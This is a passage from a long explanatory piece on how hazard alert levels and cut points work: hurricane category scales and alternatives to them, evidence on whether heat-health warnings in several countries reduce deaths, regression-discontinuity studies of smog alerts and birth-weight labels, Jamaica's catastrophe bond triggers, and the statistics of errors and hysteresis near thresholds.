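Nobody can confidently measure a hurricane's strongest wind to within 5 knots, because there is rarely an instrument in the right spot. For Ike's landfall in Texas, Berg had to reconcile 105 knots measured by an aircraft at flight level, up to 90 knots at the surface measured by an instrument on the aircraft, 114 knots measured by radar at 6,500 feet, and 83 knots measured by the best-placed anemometer on the ground. Berg settled on 95 knots by judging how these readings fit together. In 2014 the Center raised two of its estimates for the day before landfall from 90 to 95 knots.

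Forecasts add a larger error. In the five years before Ike, the Center's forecasts of maximum wind in the Atlantic missed by an average of 7 knots at 12 hours, 10 knots at 24 hours and 14 knots at 48 hours. Category 2 is only about 13 knots wide. If the errors follow a bell curve, a storm forecast to have 90-knot winds in 24 hours, in the middle of Category 2, has a 45% chance of being in that category then, and equal chances of being above or below it. Even for a 12-hour forecast, the chance of it being in Category 2 is 61%.

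More categories would not solve this problem, since forecasts of narrower categories would be wrong more often. A forecaster could instead give the probability of each category, or of damaging winds at a particular town. The Center already published maps of wind-speed probabilities in 2008. Berg judged these maps, and an experimental version for surge, more useful for Ike than the cone showing where the storm's centre might go.

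### Other ways to rate a storm

Mark Powell and Timothy Reinhold proposed a measure in 2007 that takes account of size. Their *integrated kinetic energy* adds up the energy of the moving air across the whole storm:

E = ∫ ½ρU² dV

Here ρ is the density of the air, about 1 kilogram per cubic metre, and U is the sustained wind speed at each point. The volume V is a layer one metre deep, 10 metres above the surface, covering every place where the wind exceeds a chosen speed, such as tropical-storm force. If a storm stays the same size and all its winds rise in proportion, raising its maximum wind from 95 knots (the top of Category 2) to 137 knots (the bottom of Category 5) roughly doubles the energy. Widening the storm by 44% at the same wind speeds also roughly doubles it, because the area grows with the square of the radius. So for a broad storm like Ike, this measure is a much better guide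 than the Saffir-Simpson scale to how much water to expect.

Powell and Reinhold turned the energy into two ratings, one for wind damage and one for surge and waves, with decimals up to 5.99. Calculating them requires a map of the whole wind field, while assigning a category takes only one number. Energy is also difficult to picture, because most people have some idea of a 100 mph wind but not of a terajoule. The ratings don't account for rain, so they would have given little warning of the flooding from Hurricane Florence or the flooding in the North Carolina mountains.

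The National Hurricane Center instead issues separate information for each hazard. It introduced real-time surge maps in 2014 and a storm surge watch and warning in 2017. When WLRN (2025) asked in September about replacing the scale, the Center's spokesperson Maria Torres said that the various risks would be hard to capture in one scale, and that the Center's products focus on surge, wind, rain, tornadoes and rip currents individually. This avoids combining unlike hazards, but people have to follow several warnings at once. Wehner and Kossin cite research suggesting that the category is still the part of the message people notice most.

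The Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale tries to keep the single number and put the water into it. Bloemendaal and colleagues (2021), in *Adequately reflecting the severity of tropical cyclones*, designed it for local use, so that a beach and a mountain valley can have different ratings in the same storm. Wind, surge and rain each get a category from 1 to 5, with the existing cut points for wind. Three rules then produce the overall category:

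- It is never lower than the highest of the three.
- If two hazards share the same category, and that category is 3 or above, the overall category is one higher.
- It reaches its maximum of 6 if two hazards are at 5, or if two are at 4 and the other is at 5.

A storm like Florence, with Category 1 wind, Category 4 surge and Category 5 rain, goes from a 1 to a 5 on a scale that combines the three hazards. Of the hurricanes that made landfall between 1996 and 2018, 70% would have received a higher category, and 9% would have gone up by three or more. People who have spent decades learning what a Category 3 feels like would have to relearn it. Unlike the wind category, the overall number doesn't identify the hazard, so a 5 might call for leaving the beach or for leaving a riverbank 200 miles inland. The scale therefore also includes the three separate ratings, which makes four numbers instead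 of one.

Mol and colleagues, who include developers of the new scale, tested it on 4,000 residents of coastal states in autumn 2024. They randomly assigned each person to one of the scales and showed everyone the same ten invented hurricanes, whose wind speeds, surge heights and rainfall did not vary between participants. After each warning, participants named the storm's main hazard and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to evacuate.

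| | Saffir-Simpson | Severity Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Main hazard identified, out of 10 storms | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Intention to evacuate, four storms rated at least two categories higher on the new scale | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Intention to evacuate, two storms with the same category on both scales | 3.1 | 2.7 |

People understood the hazards better with the new scale, though still not well. Wind was the main hazard in two of the ten storms, so someone who answered "wind" every time would have scored above the Saffir-Simpson group's average. But the marking was strict, and the average across both groups rose from 2.5 to 5 under more flexible criteria.

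The effect on evacuation intentions was small where the new scale gave a much higher category, and people there were already inclined to leave. Where the two scales agreed, intentions fell by twice as much, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that an 8-foot surge sounds less frightening once it is labeled Category 2. If so, the labels discouraged some people from leaving. Discouraging evacuation may be sensible for a weak storm, but one of the two storms was a Category 3, the point at which many coastal residents start to consider evacuating.

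Mol and colleagues conclude that forecasters should strongly consider switching to such a scale. Their experiment supports rating surge and rain, but it cannot show that the combined number helps, because everyone who saw the new scale also saw the three separate ratings. A third group that saw only the separate ratings would have shown whether an overall category is needed.

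## Where heat-health alerts set their levels and whether they save lives

Deaths from heat rise gradually as the weather warms, so there are no obvious points at which to set alert levels. Linsenmeier, Savazzi and Wenz (2025), in *Are Heat Warnings Effective?*, plotted daily deaths in the 16 German states against physically equivalent temperature, an index that combines air temperature with humidity, wind and radiation. Deaths rise with the index from about 20°C, but warnings begin only above 25°C and are most common at around 31.5°C.

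Warm days below the cut point are each less dangerous than the very hot days above it, but they are much more common. Suppose that in a city that normally has 100 deaths a day, forty warm days add 4 deaths each and three very hot days add 30 each. The warm days add 160 deaths in total and the very hot days add 90, so a scheme that warned only of the very hot days would miss 160 of the 250 extra deaths.

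England's summer of 2026 had a similar pattern on a larger scale. UKHSA (2026) estimates that heat caused 5,258 deaths, the most since monitoring began in 2016. Eight days in June accounted for 2,401 of them, or 300 a day. Four days in May accounted for another 792, according to Xinhua's *Heat-related deaths in England reach record high this year* (2026). That leaves roughly 2,065 deaths over the other 29 hot days, which is about 71 a day but nearly as many in total as in the June heatwave. The June heatwave still accounted for 46% of the deaths in a fifth of the hot days, so a scheme also has good reason to single out extreme heat.

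Nobody can count heat deaths directly, so UKHSA estimates them. Its *Quality and methodology information* (2026) explains that the agency takes the average number of deaths per day in a heat episode, subtracts the average for up to 28 ordinary days around it, and multiplies the difference by the number of days in the episode. A heat episode is made up of days when the mean temperature in central England is at least 20°C, plus one day on either side. The mean covers both day and night, so daytime temperatures on those days usually rise well above 20°C.

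This 20°C is also a cut point. A day at 19.5°C usually counts as ordinary, so the total leaves out any deaths its warmth caused. If that day falls in the comparison period, those deaths also make the hot spell look less deadly than it was.

In UKHSA's reports on 2023 and 2024, heat episodes also included any day when at least one region was under an amber alert. An amber alert, unlike a yellow one, could therefore add a cooler day to the statistics. Using these figures to check whether amber alerts fell on the deadliest days would have been partly circular, because the alerts helped determine which days were counted. UKHSA dropped the amber rule for its report on 2025 because operational factors had influenced the timing of that summer's amber alerts. The change did not affect the 2024 figures because there were no amber alerts that year.

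### What England's colours mean

UKHSA and the Met Office choose the colour of a heat-health alert by combining the likelihood of an impact with its severity, much as the flood forecasters do. The official names for yellow, amber and red are response, enhanced response and emergency response.

At yellow, the agency expects minor impacts on health and care services. Black Country Radio's *Yellow health alert issued* reports that when the agency issued a yellow alert in July 2026, it warned of more demand for these services from vulnerable people and a greater risk to their lives. A red alert means that healthy people are also at risk and that the heat could disrupt transport, businesses and supplies of food, water and energy, according to Care Provider Alliance's *UKHSA issues red heat-health alerts across England* (2026).

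The first alert of 2026 shows how quickly a level can change. It was England's first ever in May, before the official season starts on 1 June. UKHSA (2026) announced a yellow alert for five regions from 9 am on 22 May in a briefing note to the health service, because the forecast met its impact thresholds. UKHSA (2026) then raised the alert to amber in the same regions from 2 pm that day, warning of increased risk to vulnerable people and telling health and care services to prepare for further alerts over the summer.

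The scheme's second red alert came in June, after the first in July 2022. As first issued on 22 June, it covered six regions on 24 and 25 June, with the other three at amber. According to NHS North East London's notice to local services, *Heat health alert updated for London* (2026), the Met Office also put London under its own red warning for those two days, for a high likelihood of high impacts. The hottest day, 26 June, also had the most deaths. UKHSA can extend an alert when the forecast changes, and did so with its amber alerts in August.

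### Deaths at each level

The table compares the heat episodes of 2024 and 2025 with the first two of 2026. The figures come from UKHSA's *Heat mortality monitoring report, England* (2025 and 2026), its *Interim heat mortality monitoring report, England* (2026) and the revised totals of November 2026. An asterisk marks estimates too uncertain to rule out zero.

| Heat episode | Alerts | Highest daily mean | Heat deaths | Deaths per day |
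|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24–27 June 2024 | yellow | 20°C | 394 | 98 |
| 18–20 July 2024 | yellow | 20°C | 467 | 156 |
| 30 July–2 August 2024 | yellow | 20°C | 275 | 69 |
| 11–13 August 2024 | yellow | 20°C | 142* | 47 |
| 19–22 June 2025 | amber | 22.0°C | 253 | 63 |
| 27 June–2 July 2025 | mostly amber | 22.4°C | 203* | 34 |
| 9–15 July 2025 | mostly amber | 22.2°C | 203* | 29 |
| 17–19 July 2025 | none | 21.0°C | 146* | 49 |
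| 10–16 August 2025 | mostly yellow, one amber day | 23.7°C | 697 | 100 |
| 24–27 May 2026 | amber in five regions | 23.2°C | 792 | 198 |
| 21–28 June 2026 | red in six regions | 26.5°C | 2,401 | 300 |

The summer of 2024 was the UK's coolest since 2015, and no region had an alert above yellow. Heat still killed an estimated 1,311 people in 14 days, and the increase in deaths was statistically clear in three of the four heat episodes. In *Heat Health* (2025), a blog post for the public, UKHSA concluded that yellow alerts matter and that services need to act at every alert level.

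Some of the deaths happened when no alert was in force. In July 2024, an estimated 71 people died from heat in the North West during an episode when the region was not even under a yellow alert, though the plausible range is 2 to 140. A year later, an estimated 122 people aged 85 or over died from heat during three hot days when no part of England was under an alert.

One colour for a whole region also hides differences within it. The highest death rate of 2024 was in Cleveland, a small area in the relatively cool North East with high levels of deprivation and chronic disease. The estimate is too uncertain to be strong evidence, but it is consistent with the same temperature being more dangerous to some populations than to others. American forecasters adjust for local climate, typically issuing a heat advisory at a heat index (a measure of temperature and humidity) of 100°F in the north and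 105°F in the south. Even so, New York City lowered its threshold in 2008, and hospital admissions for heat illness among older people fell afterwards.

In the table, far fewer people died per day under the amber alerts of 2025 than under the yellow alerts of 2024, although 2025 was hotter. The amber alerts may have prevented deaths. UKHSA's statistical model uses the current summer's temperatures to predict deaths, based on how deaths varied with temperature in each region over the previous five summers. For 2025 it predicted 3,039 deaths, twice the observed 1,504. The shortfall was statistically clear only in the three episodes with widespread amber alerts.

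UKHSA rightly does not credit the alerts with the shortfall. It suggests that a warm, settled spring might have prompted people to take precautions early. It also notes that the heat in two of the amber episodes was concentrated in the south and centre, but this is a weaker explanation because the model already works region by region. The next year's figures don't show a simple link between amber alerts and fewer deaths either. The May 2026 episode had a slightly lower peak temperature than the August 2025 episode and more extensive amber alerts, but twice as many deaths per day. It followed unseasonably cool weather, so people had had little chance to get used to heat.

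### Equally hot days with and without an alert

To test whether alerts save lives, researchers have to compare alert days with days that were just as hot but had no alert. Comparing them with all other days would make alerts appear to increase deaths, since alerts fall on the hottest days. Equally hot days without alerts exist because forecasts are sometimes wrong and forecasters have some discretion.

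The largest study of this kind is Weinberger, Wu and colleagues' *Heat warnings, mortality, and hospital admissions among older adults* (2021). They used records of Americans aged 65 and over from 2006 to 2016. They paired each alert day with a day in the same county and month that had a heat index within 2°F and was not within three days of an alert. This gave them 92,029 pairs in 2,817 counties. The death rate on alert days was 1.005 times the rate on the matched days (95% confidence interval 0.997 to 1.013), so they found no sign that alerts saved lives.

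Weinberger and colleagues also compared the days in their study with days at least 5°F cooler, and found that the heat had raised deaths by only 1.1%. An alert that prevented every one of those extra deaths would therefore have lowered the ratio to about 0.99. The bottom of the confidence interval allows for a 0.3% fall in deaths, which is about a quarter of the heat deaths, or some 400 lives over the whole study. The quarter is approximate because the true effect of the heat could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.6%. The study is good evidence that alerts do not prevent most heat deaths, but it does not rule out a benefit that would easily justify the cost of sending a message.

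The result also applies mainly to borderline days. Weinberger and colleagues could not match 45% of the alert days, which had an average heat index of 106°F, compared with 101°F for the matched days. If alerts save lives mostly in extreme heat, much of the benefit would be on the days they left out. They found similar results for excessive heat warnings alone, the more serious of the two American alert types, but that analysis also included only matched days.

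People may also learn from a summer of alerts to be careful on every hot day. Deaths would then decrease on hot days without alerts too, and comparing those days with alert days would show no difference. To test for this, researchers need to compare places or periods with and without an alert system.

### Before and after Germany's system

Germany began issuing heat warnings in 2005. In *Assessing the effectiveness of the heat health warning system in preventing mortality*, Feldbusch, Schneider and colleagues studied Germany's 15 largest cities from 1993 to 2020. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they measured how much deadlier hot days were than other days before 2005, and whether that gap shrank afterwards. They trained an algorithm to identify the days before 2005 when the weather service would probably have issued a warning.

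Across all the cities, the ratio was 1.00 (confidence interval 0.98 to 1.01). This null result is more informative than the American one because heat had a larger effect on deaths in these data. Before 2005, the cities had about 16% more deaths on hot days than on other days. A 2% reduction, the largest the interval allows, would be about a seventh of that excess.

The ratio to use is 1.00, which is the prediction for a city with average characteristics. The abstract also reports a "small" protective effect with a ratio of 0.85, but this is the intercept of a regression on each city's population, population density and recreational area. It is therefore the prediction for a city where all three are zero, and no such city exists. A ratio of 0.85 would also be a very large effect, since it would eliminate the whole excess.

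Deaths on hot days were 5% or 6% lower in Berlin, Hamburg and Frankfurt than the method would predict without warnings, but 9% higher in Duisburg. The method assumes that deaths on hot days and other days would have followed parallel trends without the warnings. The trends before 2005 looked parallel in only seven cities, including Frankfurt and Duisburg but not Berlin or Hamburg. In those seven cities together, deaths on hot days were 1% higher than predicted.

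Feldbusch and colleagues did not distinguish between Germany's two warning levels, so their study cannot show whether the higher one is more effective. They also studied warnings in a country where many cities had no systematic plan for acting on them.

### A benefit that starts at 34°C

Linsenmeier and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about the same German system. They used forecast errors as a natural experiment, comparing days from 2005 to 2023 that had similar weather but a different warning status. They allowed the effect of a warning to vary with the physically equivalent temperature, T. In deaths per 100,000 people per day, their estimate is

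effect of a warning = 0.6875 − 0.0202 × T

The researchers interpret the negative second coefficient as evidence that warnings weaken the link between heat and death. But the whole expression is negative, meaning fewer deaths, only when T is above about 34°C, near the top of the sample's range of 27°C to 34.5°C.

| T | Estimated effect per 100,000 people | As a share of average daily deaths |
|---|---|---|
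| 27°C | +0.142 | +4.6% |
| 30°C | +0.082 | +2.7% |
| 34°C | about 0 | about 0 |
| 34.5°C | −0.009 | −0.3% |

Linsenmeier and colleagues rely on the slope alone, and they reasonably reject the literal reading of these figures, which is that warnings kill people on nearly all the days studied. Forecasters issue warnings on days that are dangerous in ways the data do not fully capture, so the 0.6875 probably includes some of that extra danger.

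The same bias can produce the slope. At 28°C, forecasters warn only if something else worries them, such as a run of hot nights, so days with a warning are unusually dangerous for their temperature. At 34°C they warn almost every time, so days with a warning are typical for that temperature. The gap in deaths between days with and without warnings would then shrink as the temperature rose, even if everyone ignored the warnings. The model controls for night temperature and the previous month's heat, among other things, but Linsenmeier and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how forecasters weigh these factors.

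The result also depends on when a state counts as being under a warning. In the main analysis, it counts only if all its districts are under a warning. When Linsenmeier and colleagues instead required warnings to cover a quarter, half or three quarters of the population, the slope stayed negative but the statistical evidence for it became much weaker. Their study is not strong enough to overturn the null result from the 15 cities.

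### More heat stroke on alert days

Japan's government issues a heat-stroke alert when it forecasts that the wet bulb globe temperature, an index of temperature, humidity, sun and wind, will exceed 33°C. Lester Lusher and Tim Ruberg compared days with and without alerts from 2020 to 2022 on which the index actually reached the same value. Recorded heat-stroke cases were 17% higher on days with an alert, which at first sight suggests that alerts do harm.

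Lusher and Ruberg have explained this number in two ways. In *Killer Alerts?* (2023), they suspected that alerts partly backfired, because phone location data suggested that people left home more often and visited parks, perhaps to save on air conditioning. Their later paper, *Unveiling the Unseen Illness* (2024), which divides the country into 58 alert areas rather than 44, finds only a small drop in time spent at home and no matching rise in visits elsewhere. The economists now think those people were going to hospital, because alerts led more people to recognise heat stroke and seek help, while the true number of cases probably fell. Online searches for air conditioners rose on alert days, and energy use rose slightly.

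The second explanation seems more plausible and fits the American results. Weinberger and colleagues found 9% more hospital admissions for heat stroke on alert days and 4% more for fluid and electrolyte disorders, but no rise in deaths. Either way, recorded cases are a poor measure of whether alerts work, because an alert changes how many cases doctors see. Lusher and Ruberg estimate that at least one in ten recorded cases on very hot days would have gone undetected without the alerts. The increase was four times as large in low-income neighbourhoods as in high-income ones, relative to their usual numbers.

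### Italy's alerts and the plan behind them

The most encouraging results come from Italy, which introduced a national heat plan in 2004 after the deadly summer of 2003. The plan included daily warnings for 27 cities, on a scale from 0 to 3. Level 1 means a heatwave may be coming, level 2 means a risk mainly to very vulnerable people, and level 3 means a risk to everyone that lasts more than two days. At levels 2 and 3, hospitals and care homes bring in extra staff, postpone non-urgent operations and move patients at risk into air-conditioned rooms. Some family doctors also telephone or visit their frailest patients.

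Pavanello and Valenti (2025), in *Mortality, Temperature, and Public Adaptation Policy*, analysed monthly deaths in each Italian province from 1992 to 2019. Over the whole period, each extra day with an average temperature of at least 30°C added about 19 deaths per million people, compared with a day between 10°C and 15°C. They estimate that the plan cut these additional deaths by 57%.

That estimate comes from comparing the years before and after 2004, and much else could have changed after such a memorable catastrophe. Pavanello and Valenti's other estimate, for the city warnings, is more convincing. Cities joined the system at different times, so they could compare provinces that already had warnings with provinces that did not yet have them or never got them. The warnings were associated with a 22% reduction in the effect of extreme heat on deaths. This figure would still be too high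 if, for example, air conditioning spread faster in the provinces with big cities just as the warnings arrived there.

Italian heat warnings seem to have worked at least as much by informing people as through anything the hospitals did. Pavanello and Valenti found from phone data that more people stayed at home during warnings, and that the plan had a larger effect in provinces where more people read newspapers. The initial quality and efficiency of local health care made no systematic difference. Their evidence therefore only partly supports the explanation that Italian warnings work because they set off a plan, which German ones often did not.

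A 22% reduction is also compatible with the American study, whose results do not rule out a benefit of about a quarter. But the Italian study estimates the effect of having a warning system, including anything people learn from it and do on other days, while the American study estimates the effect of issuing one more alert on a borderline day. A forecaster deciding whether to lower a cut point needs the second estimate.

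None of these estimates compares deaths under a lower alert level with deaths under a higher one on equally hot days. They give some reason to have heat warnings, but they cannot show whether three alert levels save more lives than one.

### Forecasting deaths instead of heat

A service could avoid some of these problems by forecasting the harm itself. Italy's system partly does this by basing each city's levels on how deaths there have varied with the weather. Linsenmeier and colleagues describe a newer system, Forecaster.health, which covers much of Europe. It combines weather forecasts with data on how vulnerable people are, and issues separate warnings by age and sex.

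Separate warnings make sense because the risks differ so much by age. In England in 2024, heat killed 521 per million people aged 85 and over and 111 per million aged 75 to 84, with no statistically clear effect on people under 75. A single colour for everybody is therefore bound to be too low for a care home or too high for an office.

Forecasts of deaths can also be badly wrong. UKHSA's model predicted 1,028 deaths in 2024, when 1,311 were observed, although that gap was within the margin of error. In 2025, it predicted twice as many deaths as were observed. In 2026, academics using a similar model quickly estimated about 550 deaths in England and Wales for the May heatwave and 2,200 for June. UKHSA's latest figures, for England alone, are 792 and 2,401. The model was less accurate in May, when the heat came unusually early and a good forecast would have been most useful.

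A successful warning also makes the forecast behind it look too high, because people act on the warning and fewer of them die. If the 2025 alerts did save lives, they caused part of the model's error that year, and a service that recalibrated its forecasts to match the lower toll would warn too little.

The best time to warn may also depend on whether the service issued a warning the day before. Linsenmeier and colleagues found a statistically clear benefit only on the first day of a run of warnings, and they attribute this to fatigue. Their method has the weaknesses described above, but if they are right, a warning on a fairly hot Monday could leave people less attentive on a dangerous Wednesday. A fixed threshold does not account for this effect. A rule trained on past warnings and deaths could, in principle, withhold the Monday warning, but it would need reliable evidence of how much each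 warning helps.

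## What changes at the boundary between two levels

Researchers studying heat alerts struggled to make fair comparisons because forecasters used judgement about when to warn. If a service follows a fixed rule instead, researchers can compare days just below the cut point with days just above it. These days are almost equally dangerous, but only the days above the cut point get the alert. If people behave differently on those days, the alert is probably the reason.

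Economists call this method *regression discontinuity*. They plot an outcome, such as hospital visits, against the estimate that decides the level, then fit separate lines to the cases below and above the cut point. The gap between the two lines at the cut point is the size of the cliff effect. For example, if visits rise to 100 a day as a pollution index approaches the cut point, then drop to 90 just above it, the alert prevents about 10 visits a day at that point.

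Comparing cases just above and just below the cut point shows the effect of an alert only if everything else that affects the outcome changes smoothly across the cut point, and if nobody can choose which side a case falls on. The result also applies only near the cut point, so it can't show what an alert does on a far more polluted day.

### Smog alerts in Los Angeles and Toronto

In the 1990s, California required a smog alert whenever forecast ozone reached 0.20 parts per million. Officials in the Los Angeles region followed the rule almost perfectly, so Neidell (2008), in *Information, Avoidance Behavior, and Health*, could cleanly compare days on either side of the threshold. Neidell used attendance at the Los Angeles Zoo and the Griffith Park Observatory from 1989 to 1997 to measure how much people went out.

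Zoo attendance generally rose with forecast ozone, presumably because smog forms on warm, sunny days, and then dropped sharply at 0.20. Attendance on alert days was 12% to 13% lower at the zoo than it would have been on days forecast at 0.19 without an alert, and 6% lower at the observatory, which stayed open into the evening, when ozone falls. The observatory result is less certain, since a simpler model put the drop at 3%, which could be due to chance. Temperature, humidity and carbon monoxide did not jump at 0.20, and attendance at baseball games, which were mostly played at night, did not fall.

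The *Los Angeles Times* printed the pollution forecast every day on a scale from 0 to 500, with alerts starting at 200. Its readers could see that 195 was nearly as bad as 200, but television and radio announced the alerts, and attendance still dropped when the forecast reached 200.

Neidell used regression discontinuity only for attendance. The asthma estimates rest on weaker evidence, an analysis of daily hospital admissions that adjusts for season, place and weather. A rise of 0.01 parts per million in average ozone over five days was associated with 1.1% more admissions among children aged 5 to 19, or 2.9% more once the model accounted for alerts and forecasts. The difference suggests that families kept children indoors on the worst days, hiding some of ozone's harm.

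*Effect of air quality alerts on human health* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) applied regression discontinuity to illness and death among 2.6 million people in Toronto from 2003 to 2012. The seven outcomes were deaths from heart disease and from lung disease, and hospital visits for heart attack, heart failure, stroke, asthma and chronic lung disease, according to UC San Diego's *New Research Studies Effectiveness of Air Quality Alert Programs in Canada*. Only asthma showed a clear change. Emergency visits for asthma were 25% lower on alert days, according to The Varsity's *Air quality alerts aren't enough to protect public health* (2018).

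With seven independent outcomes, there is a 30% chance that at least one would look significant even if the alerts did nothing. But asthma attacks can follow within hours of breathing bad air, so asthma is the outcome a one-day alert is most likely to improve. The asthma result also fits the evidence from Los Angeles.

Public Health Ontario's *Air pollution alerts without enforceable actions may be inadequate* (2018) notes that Toronto's alerts only gave people information and advice. Chen and colleagues suggest that enforced cuts in pollution may be necessary. In northern China, alerts can lead to factory shutdowns and traffic restrictions. *Significant Benefits of Pollution Alerts For Cleaner Air and Better Health* (2026) reports benefits from such alerts in 57 cities, but this result depends on a machine-learning model's estimate of how polluted the air would have been without them.

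### Newborns at 1,500 grams

Doctors class babies who weigh less than 1,500 grams as having "very low birth weight". In *Estimating Marginal Returns to Medical Care*, Almond, Doyle and colleagues (2008) used American birth records from 1983 to 2002 to compare babies just below that weight with babies just above it. Hospitals spent about $4,000 more on those just below, on top of an average of $40,000. Lighter babies are normally more likely to die, but those just below the line were about one percentage point less likely to die within a year. Almond and colleagues estimated the cost of saving a life this way at around $550,000.

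The economists Barreca, Guldi, Lindo and Waddell objected that the result depended heavily on babies recorded at or very near 1,500 grams. Some hospitals round birth weights, so an unusual number of babies are recorded at exactly that weight, and they may differ from babies of similar weight for reasons unrelated to the label. Suppose the death rate is 5% on both sides of the line, except that 40% of the babies just above it come from hospitals that round, where the rate is 7%. The average just above the line is then 5.8%, and the comparison shows a false benefit of 0.8 percentage points.

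Almond and colleagues replied in *The Role of Hospital Heterogeneity in Measuring Marginal Returns to Medical Care* (2012). When they left out the babies nearest the cutoff, the estimated benefit shrank but remained large. The benefit was concentrated in hospitals they classed as low-quality, where leaving those babies out made little difference to the estimate. This makes it more likely that the label saved lives in those hospitals, but the original estimate for all hospitals is probably too high.

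### Two readings of a jump

The jump in survival suggests that the label works, because the babies who received it got more care and more of them lived. Babies just above the line, at practically the same risk, went without the extra care. If that care saves lives at 1,499 grams, it would almost certainly save lives at 1,501. American regulators at the time valued a life saved at several million dollars, far more than the estimated $550,000 cost of saving one with the extra care. If the estimate is even roughly right, hospitals should have extended this care to heavier babies. The study cannot show how much heavier, because it measures the benefit only at the line.

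A jump in what people do is less worrying, because acting and not acting are about equally good at a well-placed cut point, so ending up slightly on the wrong side does little harm. The farmer with a cost-loss ratio of 0.3 does nothing at a 29% chance of damage, for an expected loss of £2,900, and spends £3,000 on protection at 31%, so the expected expense rises by only £100. The drop in zoo attendance therefore doesn't show that 0.20 was the wrong cut point for smog alerts. Whether it was depends on how much harm the alerts prevented and how much people valued the outings they gave up.

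Some boundaries hardly matter for decisions. As Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica in October 2025, the National Hurricane Center said there was "no practical difference" between landfall at Category 4 and at Category 5, because both cause catastrophic wind damage.

### A bond that pays at a line

The payout on Jamaica's $150 million *catastrophe bond* depended on a different measure of the same storm. The World Bank issued the bond on Jamaica's behalf in 2024. Investors in such a bond earn high interest but lose some or all of their money to the insured country if a specified disaster happens.

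Jamaica's catastrophe bond divided the island and the surrounding sea into 19 boxes, each with its own cut point for central air pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. The bond paid out if a storm entered a box with pressure at or below the cut point. The smallest payout was 30% of the bond, or $45 million, and stronger storms brought more, up to the full amount, according to Insurance Journal (2024). A difference of one millibar at the cut point could therefore decide whether Jamaica received $45 million or nothing.

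Hurricane Beryl passed 15 to 20 nautical miles south of the island in July 2024. Its pressure was 959 millibars on the afternoon it passed and 960 six hours later, according to the official storm report, *Hurricane Beryl* (Beven, Fritz and Alaka, 2025). Hurricane Melissa came ashore 15 months later at an estimated 892 millibars (National Hurricane Center, *Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update*, 2025). The later pressure figure for Melissa and the storm's toll come from The Weather Network's *305 km/h*.

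| | Beryl, 2024 | Melissa, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Central pressure near or at Jamaica | 959–960 millibars | 892 millibars, later 897 |
| Deaths in Jamaica | 4 | 45 |
| Damage in Jamaica | $995 million | nearly $9 billion |
| Payout from the bond | nothing | $150 million |

Sources disagree on how narrowly Beryl missed the trigger. Artemis' *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe*, an early analysis in the trade press, found that the storm crossed one box with a cut point of 950 millibars and another with 940, so the smallest miss was about 9 millibars. The next closest box had a cut point of 960, so a storm of the same strength might have triggered a payout on a track slightly further north. Plenum, one of the bond's investors, counted six boxes that the storm crossed without meeting the trigger in any of them. In Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger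 a catastrophe bond* (2024), Robert Muir-Wood of Moody's said the pressure was only one or two millibars too high in one or two zones.

The V20, a group of countries highly exposed to climate change, complained that such rigid triggers protect investors and leave Jamaica vulnerable. Michael Bennett of the World Bank replied in *Fortune* that these bonds are for rare disasters: "The parameter isn't the fine print, it is the print." *World Bank Settles Catastrophe Bond*, from Jamaica's Ministry of Finance, had likewise described the bond as cover for a direct hit by a high-intensity hurricane, which Beryl was not. Jamaica also had other insurance, some of which paid out after Beryl.

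Those are good reasons for the bond to pay less after Beryl than after Melissa, but they don't justify a jump from nothing to $45 million. Melissa did about nine times as much damage as Beryl, so if the bond had covered the same share of the damage from both storms, Jamaica would have received about $17 million after Beryl.

A fixed trigger makes payment fast because nobody has to inspect the damage first. The bond's calculation agent confirmed the full payout nine days after Melissa's landfall. Xuan You's *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid* describes this as accepting *basis risk*, the risk that the payout will not match the loss, in exchange for speed.

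The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) describes the replacement, a $200 million bond with the same kind of grid. The smallest payout is still 30%, so meeting the trigger now raises the payout from zero to at least $60 million. The estimated chance of a payout in any year is 3.86%, up from 2.34% for the 2024 bond. This increase doesn't necessarily mean the trigger is easier to reach, because a different company modelled the risk.

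### Errors near a cut point

The two figures for Melissa's pressure at landfall differ by 5 millibars, which didn't affect the outcome because the storm was so far past the trigger. An error of that size can determine the level when a storm is closer to a cut point.

If an estimate's errors follow a bell curve, the chance that it lands on the wrong side of a cut point depends only on how many standard errors separate the true value from the cut point. A standard error is the typical size of the estimate's errors.

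| Distance of the true value below the cut point | Chance that the estimate lands above it |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Half a standard error | 31% |
| One standard error | 16% |
| Two standard errors | 2% |

In the flood-prone city, a red warning starts at 70%. If the true chance of heavy rain is 65% and the forecaster's standard error is 5 points, the office will issue a red warning and close the schools unnecessarily 16% of the time.

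False alarms can outnumber correct alerts when dangerous days are rare. If 100 days are one standard error below a cut point and 10 days are one standard error above it, the service will issue about 16 false alerts and 8 correct ones. The smog alerts had a worse record. Fewer than 20% of the 104 alerts in the zoo's area were correct, and another 35 days exceeded 0.20 without an alert. The alerts therefore covered at most 20 of the roughly 55 days they were meant for.

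These errors helped Neidell's study because, if meteorologists could not tell a 0.19 day from a 0.20 day, people planning a trip to the zoo could not either. But the errors are purely harmful to anyone who has to act on the alert level.

### Steadying the level

A service that updates its alert level every day may change the level even when the true risk stays the same, because each new estimate has its own error. If the true risk stays exactly at the cut point and each day's error is independent, the level is equally likely to be high or low on any day and will change about 15 times in 30 days. If the true risk is one standard error below the cut point, the level will still change about 8 times. Real errors often persist from one day to the next, which makes changes less frequent.

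One remedy is a *hysteresis rule*, which sets a higher threshold for moving up a level than for moving back down. Thermostats use this rule to avoid switching the heating on and off every minute. Another remedy is a minimum stay, which keeps a level in force for a set time after each rise. The table compares examples of both remedies with a single cut point, again assuming independent errors.

| Rule | Changes in 30 days, with the risk steady at the cut point | Average days to raise the level after the risk rises to half a standard error above | The same, for two standard errors above |
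|---|---|---|---|
| Single cut point | 15 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Up at one standard error above, down at one below | 5 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Minimum stay of seven days after each rise | 6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The hysteresis rule removes two thirds of the changes in alert level, but it more than doubles the delay in raising the level when the risk rises only slightly. It adds little delay when the rise is large, because the estimate usually passes the higher threshold at once. For a hazard that kills within hours, even a short delay may be unacceptable.

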